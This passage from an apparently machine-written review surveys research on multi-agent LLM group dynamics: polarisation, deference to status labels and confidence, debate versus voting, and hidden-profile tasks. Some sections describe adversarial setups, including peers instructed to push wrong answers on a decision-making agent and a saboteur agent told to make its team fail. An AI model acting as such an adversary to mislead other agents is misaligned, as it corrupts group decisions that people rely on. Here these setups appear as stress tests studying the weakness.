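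One possible cause is homophily, the tendency to associate with similar others. No prompt told the agents to prefer like-minded contacts, but the software made it easy to do so. It showed each agent its contact's opinion, asked whether the agent would enjoy continuing the conversation, and assigned a random replacement if the agent declined. By the end, 48.5% to 88.3% of exchanges were between agents in the same camp. When Piao and colleagues fixed the contacts or drew them at random, one camp grew to about 75% of the population. The second camp seems to survive because its members can avoid the first.

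In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*, Hashemi and Macy found the same preference for similar contacts (homophily) among 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social media platform for AI agents.

Personas can't explain the split, since the agents had none beyond being "someone who cares about" the issue. Little is known about whether personas would make such splits better or worse. As *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) points out, researchers usually assign personality traits as background in simulations and don't vary them to see what changes.

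The prompts are a more likely contributor. Every round, they asked agents to argue for one position, first to themselves and then to others. Neutrality is hard to argue for, and when one neutral agent was asked for its reasons, it wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. Piao and colleagues added a check that made agents rewrite inconsistent messages and reconsider implausible changes of opinion. With the check, the two camps still formed but were similar in size. However, the check introduces its own bias, because it gives agents a reason to keep their positions.

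The instructions don't produce camps on every subject. When the agents discussed whether the Earth is flat, all of them strongly rejected the idea within ten rounds. The model's knowledge probably caused that outcome, as it did for the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups in Yang's test. A simulation without the self-persuasion step would show how much that step contributes to the camps on political issues.

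The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Piao and colleagues found a backfire effect in only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents, so their agents rarely moved away from opponents' views either. Agents became more extreme mainly after contact with more extreme members of their own camp, so they were still moving towards a neighbour's view. Yang's conclusion applies to networks where agents can't choose their contacts. If agents can drop contacts they disagree with, two camps can form even when almost no agents move away from their opponents' views.

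## Deference to senior, confident and talkative agents

In most of the experiments so far, an agent's peers differed only in what they answered or which group they belonged to. People in groups also notice who is senior, who sounds sure and who does most of the talking. Agents can pick up some of these cues from text, but following the cues helps a group only if the members who show them are more likely to be right.

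### Expectation states theory

When people work on a task in a small group, a few members soon talk more and have more influence than the rest, even when everyone starts out as an equal. The pattern then stays much the same. Who gains this influence often depends on gender, race or occupation, even when these are irrelevant to the task. The sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed expectation states theory to explain this. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) reviews the theory and adapts its standard experiment to agents.

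According to the theory, members form expectations of how useful each person's contributions will be, based partly on status cues such as rank or education. When the others expect a lot from a member, that member gets more chances to speak, makes more suggestions and has more influence, and the others judge those suggestions more favourably. This seems to confirm the original expectation, whether or not it was accurate.

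Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch tested the theory in 1972 with pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel. The two sat apart, and each believed the other held a different rank. On each of 20 to 30 trials, they judged whether a rectangle contained more black or more white. The difference was so hard to see that either answer was about equally likely. Each subject made a first choice, learned the partner's choice and made a final one. The instructions encouraged subjects to take advice and to care only whether their final choice was right. The researchers counted how often subjects kept their first choice when their partner disagreed. Subjects deferred more to a partner of higher rank, although rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

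Researchers use "dominance" to mean speaking more, winning others over, and sometimes being the most competent. These tend to go together in groups of people, because someone who seems competent gets more time to speak and so more chances to persuade. Strictly, only influence over the outcome is dominance. An agent can write at length without changing anyone's answer, and an agent that persuades all the others may still be wrong.

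### A senior and a junior agent

Barkett used film reviews instead of rectangles. Two agents separately rated how positive a review was, from 0 to 1. The experimenter then introduced them to each other, showed them both ratings and let them revise their own. An agent counted as deferring if it moved its rating by more than 0.01 towards its partner's. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Others paired GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model from 2023. Each row of the table covers about 500 reviews.

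| First agent and second agent | Status labels | First agent deferred | Second agent deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 nano | Senior and junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior and junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior and senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
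| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

With identical models, the labels alone produced a gap of 35 percentage points. But the prompts came close to ordering one agent to defer. They called one agent the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgment took precedence. In a pilot that described only the agents' credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points, small enough to be due to chance. Barkett concludes that the models respond more to instructions about rank than to the subtler cues that people use. However, titles can matter without such an instruction. Hu and Qu's small models gave in to a wrong answer more often when it came from a panel of experts.

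For the mixed pairs, Barkett concludes that capability outweighs the label, because GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its label. The evidence for this is weak. If capability were what mattered, the stronger model should have deferred less than the weaker one when their labels were equal, but it deferred about as often. It is also unclear how either agent could have judged the other's capability, because the published prompts never name the partner's model and the partner contributed only a number.

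GPT-3.5 Turbo may ignore rank labels whichever model it is paired with. Testing two GPT-3.5 Turbo agents together would have settled this, but Barkett didn't do so. The higher rates in mixed pairs may also come from how the experiment counts deference. An agent can't move towards its partner's rating if both gave the same one, and two copies of one model probably give the same rating more often than two different models do.

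The senior label did make GPT-4.1 nano much less likely to revise its ratings, both with a copy of itself and with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Barkett recorded whether agents changed their ratings, but not by how much or whether the new ratings were better, so this resistance to change could have been useful or harmful.

### Outnumbering, outarguing and outtalking

Wrong agents can also gain influence through their numbers, their ability or the length of their arguments. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, varied each of these. One "representative" agent read the answers and reasons of five peers and then decided for the group. The experimenters had told some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer, so any influence those peers had came from something other than being right.

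The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all released in 2024 or 2025. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, from a test of choosing software tools, and from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions come with a text that gives the answer, while others come with a text that doesn't, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined.

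The table shows the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 14B representative. Unless stated otherwise, its peers were copies of the same model and gave one-sentence reasons.

| Adversaries among the five peers | BBQ gender questions, answer in the text | MMLU-Pro science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 42.5% |
| One | 81.4% | 42.8% |
| One, writing three paragraphs | 71.9% | 42.5% |
| Two | 65.1% | 40.8% |
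| Three | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Three, using the smaller Qwen2.5 7B | 55.7% | 31.3% |
| Five | 19.7% | 8.3% |

The number of adversaries had the largest effect. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same MMLU-Pro subjects fell from 53.8% with no adversaries to 41.2% with three and 19.5% with five. The reasoning model o4-mini, facing GPT-4o adversaries, also became less accurate as their number grew, falling from 98.6% with two to 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five on BBQ questions about race that the text didn't give enough information to answer. When the text gave the answer, its accuracy was still 71.7% with five adversaries.

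These drops probably overstate how readily agents yield. Each added adversary replaced an honest peer, so the representative had one fewer source of right answers as well as one more source of wrong ones. The representative also gave no answer of its own beforehand. Its instructions were to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", so an agent that went along with five unanimous peers was more or less following them.

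Stronger adversaries were generally more persuasive. Ko and colleagues call this perceived expertise, but the representative never learned which models its peers used. It may have judged them to be experts or just read better arguments. Sometimes adversaries from the representative's own model family did more damage than stronger ones from another family. When the representative was Qwen2.5 7B, three Qwen2.5 14B adversaries reduced its MMLU-Pro accuracy to 22.6%, compared with 25.2% for three GPT-4o adversaries. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find writing that resembles their own more convincing. On BBQ, however, the GPT-4o adversaries did more damage, leaving accuracy at 67.0%, compared with 69.7% for Qwen2.5 14B.

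The test of length draws on the "babble hypothesis", which holds that people who talk the most tend to become leaders of small groups. The test lengthened a single adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, or from about 53 to 254 words on the gender questions in the table, while the honest peers kept to one sentence. The longer argument lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score by about 10 points on BBQ questions whose text gave the answer, by almost nothing on those whose text didn't, and by less than 2 points in every area of MMLU-Pro.

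Ko and colleagues conclude that one long-winded agent can do as much harm as a larger group of adversaries. Their results for Qwen2.5 7B support this, since its score on the gender questions fell 3.2 points with the longer argument and 3.5 with a second adversary. Qwen2.5 14B, however, fell 9.5 points with the longer argument and 16.2 with the second adversary.

Three paragraphs also contain more claims than one sentence, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. In one example, the text describes a man who has just started counselling at a crisis centre and a woman who is an experienced therapist and was able to help. The question is who provides counselling. One adversary argued for five sentences that the text didn't say, and the representative agreed, borrowing its phrasing. The argument is wrong but not absurd, and its content may have persuaded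 the representative. Padding the one-sentence argument without adding claims would be a better test of length.

Rhetorical style had a smaller effect. Ko and colleagues told three adversaries to stress their credentials, their logic or the reader's emotions. On BBQ questions whose text gave too little information to answer, these adversaries lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score by up to 7 points more than three plainly worded adversaries did. The rhetoric made no difference when the text gave the answer, and it did not make Qwen2.5 7B easier to sway.

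### When agents say how sure they are

People's voices and faces show how confident they are, and pairs make better joint decisions when they can tell each other how confident they feel. Agents can show confidence only in writing, and in most group debates they aren't asked to state it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, explain why it could help. They start from an earlier mathematical model of debate among copies of one language model. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and, after each round, adds one point for each answer it sees. If the agents' tallies give the right answer a 60% share, then on average 60% of their next answers are right, so 60% of the new points go to the right answer and its expected share stays the same. In this model, discussion can change the result of a particular debate but doesn't raise accuracy on average.

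Suppose that agents weight each answer by its stated confidence, from 0 to 10, and that right answers average 8 and wrong ones 4. Out of ten answers, the six right ones add 48 points and the four wrong ones add 16, so the group moves towards the right answer. If the wrong answers average 8 and the right ones 4, the totals are 32 and 24, and the group moves the other way. In this model, stating confidence helps only if agents are more confident when they are right. Real agents don't just count, though, since Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents followed a lone dissenter more often when it was right.

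Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested the idea with pairs of agents. GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, and each agent gave its answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. Because language models are often overconfident, the researchers also calibrated the scores, aiming for a scale on which about 70% of the answers with a score of 70 would be right. The most successful method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to a separate set of questions, then uses it to convert each raw score into a more realistic one.

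On MMLU, Llama answered 82.0% of the questions correctly by itself, 76.7% after a debate without scores, and 83.4% after a debate with calibrated scores. Much of the benefit of the scores therefore seems to be that Llama no longer abandoned correct answers to agree with a weaker partner. GPT-4o mini also improved, from 79.8% after a debate without scores to 81.4% with them.

Even with confidence scores, debate was sometimes less accurate than a single model. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone was right 76.0% of the time. Its debates with GPT-4o mini gave the right answer 69.3% of the time without scores and 74.8% at best with them. When Lin and Hooi calibrated the scores by sorting them into bins and replacing each score with the average accuracy of its bin, the debates were right 67.5% of the time, less often than with no scores.

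When the two agents disagreed, the researchers picked one of their answers at random if there were no confidence scores, and took the more confident agent's answer if there were. This difference also accounts for part of the improvement in the pairs' final answers, but it can't explain the improvement in each agent's own answers.

Confidence also affected which agent persuaded the other. In the MMLU debates where one agent corrected the other, the correcting agent started out more confident on average, by 81.0 to 71.6 when Phi-4 corrected GPT-4o mini and by 72.5 to 68.0 when GPT-4o mini corrected Phi-4. The correct agent prevailed in these cases, but a wrong and overconfident agent could prevail in the same way.

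Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, give a formula that shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that two agents disagree, that exactly one is right, and that their errors are independent. If they state confidences *c₁* and *c₂*, the probability that the first is right is

*c₁*(1 − *c₂*) / [*c₁*(1 − *c₂*) + *c₂*(1 − *c₁*)]

If two agents give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, with confidences of 95% and 70%, the first is right with probability 89%, assuming that both confidences are accurate and the agents' errors are independent. The group should then follow the first agent. But if that agent is right only 60% of the time when it states 95%, the probability falls to 39%, and the group should follow the second agent. Calibration would lead the group to the second agent by replacing the stated 95% with 60%.

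Agreement can mislead a group too. If two independent agents are each 80% sure of the same answer, the chance that it is right is

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

After a discussion, though, the second agent may only be repeating the first, in which case the chance is still 80%. Elahi and colleagues correct for this by converting the probabilities to log-odds, adding them and multiplying the sum by a discount between 0 and 1, which they estimate from other questions. A discount of 0.5 brings the 94% back down to 80%. In tests on 30 pairings of open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the discount made the groups' stated confidence much more realistic without changing their answers.

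Lin and Hooi's calibration corrects the scores agents state, but not how they use a partner's score. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their agents both to state accurate scores and to use their peers' scores. If an agent states confidence *w* (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), part of its reward is proportional to log *w* when it is right and to log(1 − *w*) when it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 70%, so it gains nothing by bluffing. Agents are also rewarded for answering correctly after reading their peers' answers and scores, which gives them a reason to take those scores into account. These changes, together with starting debates from a more varied set of answers, outperformed both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six sets of reasoning questions.

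### Networks in which a few agents get most of the attention

When agents can choose whom to listen to, small differences in attention may grow. In many human networks, members who already have many connections attract most of the new ones, a pattern called preferential attachment. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) looked for this pattern in networks of 100 agents that answered questions together or debated them.

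Each network had two types of agent, which differed in model or assigned role, and grew step by step from four agents. The software chose which agents met, and one then wrote a message to persuade the other to connect. The receiver decided how much attention to give the message, measured in text length, extra rounds of conversation and reasoning effort.

The software itself favoured the type that was ahead. When it chose an existing agent to send a message, the probability that the sender belonged to type R was

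(*D_R* + *ξN_R*) / (*D* + *ξN*)

Here *D_R* is the attention that type R's messages have received so far, *N_R* is the number of type R agents, *D* and *N* are the totals for both types, and *ξ* is a constant that gives every agent some chance. For example, if *ξ* is 1, half of the 100 agents belong to type R, and they have received 60 of the 100 units of attention, the probability is (60 + 50) / (100 + 100), or 55%. Part of the concentration is therefore built into the formula. But type R's 60% share of past attention leads to only 55% of the new opportunities, so a lasting gap also requires receivers to favour one type's messages.

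The stronger model generally became more prominent in pairings such as GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini, or Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. An agent's role could also make it more prominent. When every agent used Gemini 3.5 Flash, agents assigned to explain an answer gained more influence than those assigned to verify it, and proponents gained more than opponents. Agents in the more prominent roles kept their advantage even when Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave them a weaker Gemini model than the other agents had. They call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep qualified people out of top jobs.

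One test measured how prominent agents affect a group's answers. With the finished networks frozen, the agents exchanged information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. When the prominent agents were reliable, the share of agents with right answers rose and the share repeating false claims fell. When the prominent agents were unreliable, the opposite happened. All the agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the test compares more and less reliable sources within one model, not strong and weak models.

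Zhang and Krishnamurthy then made the less prominent agents pay less attention to messages from the more prominent ones. Accuracy in the question-answering task rose modestly where the prominent agents were unreliable and gradually fell where they were reliable. Spreading attention more evenly therefore doesn't always improve accuracy. A developer first has to check the agents' answers against known ones, because an agent's prominence doesn't show whether it is reliable.

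## Whether the member who is right can persuade the rest

An agent that has found the right answer but has no senior title or allies can improve the group's decision only by persuading the others.

### What groups of people manage

Psychologists call an answer demonstrable if a group member who has found it can show the others that it is right, as with a short algebra proof. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on people. When answers are demonstrable, groups often adopt the right one once a member explains it, and they can match or beat their best member if they can also tell who the expert is. Groups that can't tell usually beat their average member but not their best one. When researchers reveal the expert, groups reliably reach the expert's level.

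People do worse when no member has the whole answer. Social psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the best option appears only when members pool what each knows privately. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four members choose between three places of shelter. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide blocks its walking trails. Each member knows one more fact:

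- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway.

On three tasks of this kind, 12.5% of the people in Li and colleagues' groups chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% afterwards. When everyone had all the facts from the start, 60.4% chose correctly without any discussion. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups talk far more about what everyone already knows than about what only one member knows.

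### Agents that keep useful facts to themselves

GPT-4.1 agents did worse than people on the same three tasks. Their accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts. Li and colleagues then built a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. After discussion, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, while GPT-5 nano did not benefit from discussion.

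The agents could use the facts once they had them. In a test on 18 of the tasks, the software added everything an agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The starting scores are much lower than the same models' scores on the larger set of tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But with final scores above 90%, reasoning failures must have been rare.

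Getting agents to speak up is harder. Weaker models often agreed on a popular option before anyone had mentioned the private facts. Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy only to 46.7% on the three original tasks. A more structured procedure did better. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, accuracy reached 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

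Simply adding a dissenter is less reliable. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Teams with one expert

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams in which one member has all the relevant knowledge, unlike in a hidden profile, where nobody starts out right. The four agents on each team first answered privately, then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each then gave a final answer, and the team's answer was decided by majority vote.

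Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In two, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. The third was a hidden profile about candidates for student president. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. One agent, the expert, received the information behind the correct ranking. The table shows the ranking error, which is the total number of places the items are from their correct positions.

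| Task | Expert alone | Four experts | One expert, not revealed | One expert, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Four experts did about as well together as one expert alone, so the discussion itself did little harm. Teams with a single expert did much worse. On the two survival tasks, knowing who the expert was made little difference, even though the prompt that revealed the expert told the others to start from its complete ranking and avoid averaging. Groups of people usually reach the expert's level once they know who the expert is, but Pappu and colleagues take that comparison from earlier studies and did not test human groups themselves.

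They also gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Two are new here: Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The expert could now change from question to question. If any member had answered correctly before the discussion, the experimenters treated that member as the expert, choosing at random if there were several.

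To measure how far a team falls short, Pappu and colleagues use the relative synergy gap:

(*expert's accuracy* − *team's accuracy*) / *expert's accuracy*

The team for Humanity's Last Exam consisted of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At least one of them was right on 47.5% of the questions, but the team got 28.0% right when it didn't know who the expert was. The relative gap is (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, or 41.1%.

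| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not revealed | Team, expert revealed | At least one member right | Relative synergy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% | 20.3% |

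The gaps in the last column come from teams that didn't know who the expert was, although the paper's abstract and conclusion attribute them to teams that did. For teams that knew, the same formula gives gaps of 4% to 24%.

The standard is also demanding because it compares the team with an imaginary member that is right whenever any real member is, and some of those right answers are lucky guesses. If four agents guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time but would have no argument to offer the others. Teams that didn't know which member was the expert did clearly worse than the best single model only on MATH-500. Teams that did know scored higher than that model on four of the five benchmarks. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

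### Compromise, team size and sabotage

On the survival tasks, the experts lost influence mainly through bargaining. In one Moon discussion, the expert argued against moving the heating unit up the list because the spacesuits already regulate temperature. Another agent called the expert's points valid, then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro classify remarks in the transcripts, then compared how often each kind occurred with how far the team fell short of its expert. Teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further short (a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the student election), while those whose non-experts deferred more came closer to the expert's ranking (−0.44 and −0.68). Teams also did worse when the expert made concessions. The correlations were not significant for the yacht task.

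Compromise would plausibly cause errors in a ranking, though these correlations don't establish that it did. If an item belongs in twelfth place and the others want it fourth, settling on eighth only halves the error. A multiple-choice question usually has no middle option, so the gaps on GPQA and MMLU-Pro probably have other causes.

Larger teams fell further behind their expert. In teams of two, four and eight agents, size correlated with the shortfall on all three human tasks (0.32 to 0.59). But each team had only one expert, whose share of the vote fell from half to an eighth. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding members who know less, which isn't necessarily the effect of size.

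A lone saboteur had little influence either. The results barely changed when the experimenters gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team perform badly. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the habit of compromise protects a team from bad members but also keeps it from making full use of good ones. The evidence is thin, because each condition had only three runs and the ranking was so bad that the other agents could easily have recognised it as wrong. Ko and colleagues also found that one adversary usually did little damage, but three did a great deal.

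### Overturning a wrong majority

A ranking of survival gear is partly a matter of opinion, so a fairer test of persuasion would use problems on which the member who is right can prove it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles with four to nine characters, who are knights (always truthful), knaves (always lying) or spies (free to do either). The agents, usually three, read the characters' statements and work out each character's type. They discuss one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent may revise its answer for that character.

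An agent that began in a majority that was right ended up right more than 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a majority that was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, only 3.6%. These reversals from wrong to right were rare, but of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, they had the strongest positive link with the group's final accuracy.

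Groups also did much better on the puzzles after debate. They solved 17.3% of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69.3% afterwards, and 3.3% and 36.0% of the eight-character ones. Part of the group's gain may come from GPT-5, which broke ties, but individual agents improved too, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the smallest puzzles. The debate also led the agents through each puzzle step by step, which could have helped even an agent working alone, but Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

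Batra and colleagues compared debates among three copies of a small model with a control in which the same agents reconsidered their answers without seeing one another's messages. When most agents started with the same wrong answer, all three ended up agreeing on it in 76% of debates, for both Qwen and Llama. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Discussion therefore led the dissenting agent to adopt the wrong answer more often than it corrected the majority.

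The agent that is right may never make its case. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models a group's success using only two quantities: how often a single agent is right and how often a dissenter withholds its disagreement. Below a critical rate of withholding, discussion can do better than a vote even when the first majority is wrong.

### The argument that discussion adds nothing on average

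*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. In its tally model, an agent adds one point for every answer it sees, including its own, then picks each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues started from the same model in their work on confidence.

Suppose an agent has *n* points in total, and that a share *p* of them belongs to the right answer. It sees *m* answers from agents with the same beliefs, so on average *mp* of them are right. Its expected new share is

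(*np* + *mp*) / (*n* + *m*) = *p*

Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value is always its present value, a martingale.

In this example, three agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. The table shows what can happen after one exchange.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new share for the right answer |
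|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new shares still average exactly 60%, because discussion made some groups better and others worse by amounts that cancel out. A vote before the exchange would be right 64.8% of the time, and a vote afterwards 64.2%. Accuracy drops slightly because the agents' answers now all depend on how the first round happened to go, so their mistakes are no longer independent.

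The result depends on strong assumptions. The agents start with identical beliefs and each sees everyone's answers, though the theorem also covers other groups in which each agent's belief always equals the average belief of the agents it sees. Most importantly, every answer counts as one point regardless of the reasons given for it, so a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one. The model assumes that no agent can demonstrate that an answer is right, so we can't use it to find out whether agents can.

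The experiments are better evidence on that question. Choi, Zhu and Li ran groups of five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B on seven sets of questions. The agents' average individual accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. For Llama, a vote without discussion was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the best of nine forms of debate. The figures for Qwen were 76.9% and 73.8%, but that difference comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99.0% and the debate 76.0%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. Overall, the results agree with Hao and colleagues' finding that an exchange improved the vote no more than a second attempt alone did.

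Choi, Zhu and Li gave right answers an advantage by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning them. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. Real systems have no answer key, so their agents would have to recognise good reasoning themselves.

Later work relaxes the assumption that all answers have equal influence. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds points for each agent's critique of the discussion, and shows that expected accuracy rises if training makes those critiques favour the correct answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues that, under different assumptions, debate can beat a vote.

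Whether the member who is right can persuade the rest seems to depend on the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, found that debate brought no improvement over a vote among Qwen2.5 3B agents but did among agents using the newer Qwen3 4B. The paper scores each answer by counting the peers who support it and adding points for evidence that an agent has checked. If three peers support a wrong answer and one supports the right one, the right answer wins only if checking gives it over two more points than the wrong one, leaving aside any initial preference.

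They also tested whether agents respond to the content of an argument. They removed every stated answer from peers' reasoning and compared right and wrong arguments of the same length. On two sets of questions, both Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B favoured the right answer more after reading right arguments than after reading wrong ones, so these agents were responding to more than the number of peers who gave each answer.

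Even so, the agents lost many right answers. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, four slightly altered versions of Qwen3 4B answered 300 exam questions. At first, at least one agent was right on 84.0% of the questions, and the group's vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. So on at least 7.7% of the questions, at least one agent started with the right answer but none had it at the end.

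### Obeying a label and weighing expertise

Barkett's "junior" agents moved towards a "senior" partner in 59.2% of trials, yet Pappu and colleagues' agents bargained with a known expert rather than deferring. The results differ partly because the experiments count different things. Barkett counted even a tiny move towards the partner, so an agent that rated a film review 0.4, met a senior partner who said 0.9 and settled on 0.5 would count as deferring. In the survival tasks, a similarly small concession would count as a compromise, and most of the error would remain.

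Agents' statements of agreement are also a poor guide to whether they have been persuaded. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates on opinion questions among recent models (GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8 and Inkling). Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of their replies when instructed to be friendly, and in 9.5% to 19.3% when instructed to be hostile. Yet in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, an agent's last choice was the same as its first. The questions had no right answer, so agents were not wrong to keep their first choice, but their expressions of agreement mostly reflected the tone they had been told to take.

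Forceful enough instructions can make agents defer to the expert. Pappu and colleagues used a program to search for the most effective wording. On the Moon task, it found a prompt that told agents to copy the expert's ranking by default, and the team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, close to the expert's 13.6. On SimpleQA, the best prompt told agents that the expert's first answer was known to be correct, and the team came within about two points of the upper limit.

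Neither result shows that the agents can judge expertise. On the benchmarks, the experimenters used the answer key to choose the expert, so the expert's first answer was wrong only when every other member's was wrong too. Deferring to that answer could therefore never make the team lose a right one. Testing whether agents can judge expertise requires experts who are sometimes wrong while another member is right, to see whether agents follow an expert more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Hu and Qu's "panel of experts" was always wrong, and their small models usually followed it.

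## Whether agents settle into different roles

A group can also use its members' differences by dividing the work, so that one member plans, another checks and a third settles disagreements. Developers often write such roles into the prompts. It is harder to establish whether agents take on roles that nobody gave them, because two agents can behave differently without either having a role.

### Task leaders and well-liked members

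In 1955, Bales and his colleague Philip Slater described how roles develop in small discussion groups with no appointed leader. Members met several times and rated one another on ideas and popularity. According to the summary in *Establishing the Convergent Validity of Role and Leadership Differentiation Through Causal Modeling* (Riedesel and Seem, 1976), the most active members scored highest on ideas but were also the most disliked, and the most popular member was, on average, the second most active. Bales (1955), in *How People Interact in Conferences*, called these two leaders the "idea man" and the "best-liked man".

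Bales explained the split as a way of restoring balance. He argued that a member who pushes the group through its task upsets some of the others, and a second member becomes popular by easing the tension. Slater found that rankings of members by their ideas and by how well they were liked agreed less at a group's fourth meeting than at its first, which may mean the two roles were separating.

Riedesel and Seem consider Bales's data misleading. They also point out that researchers had confused having separate leaders for ideas and popularity with having no correlation between the two rankings. Suppose five members rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ideas and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on popularity. The group has separate leaders, yet the two rankings are almost the same (a correlation of 0.9). If the popularity ranking is 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 instead, one person leads on both, but the correlation is zero.

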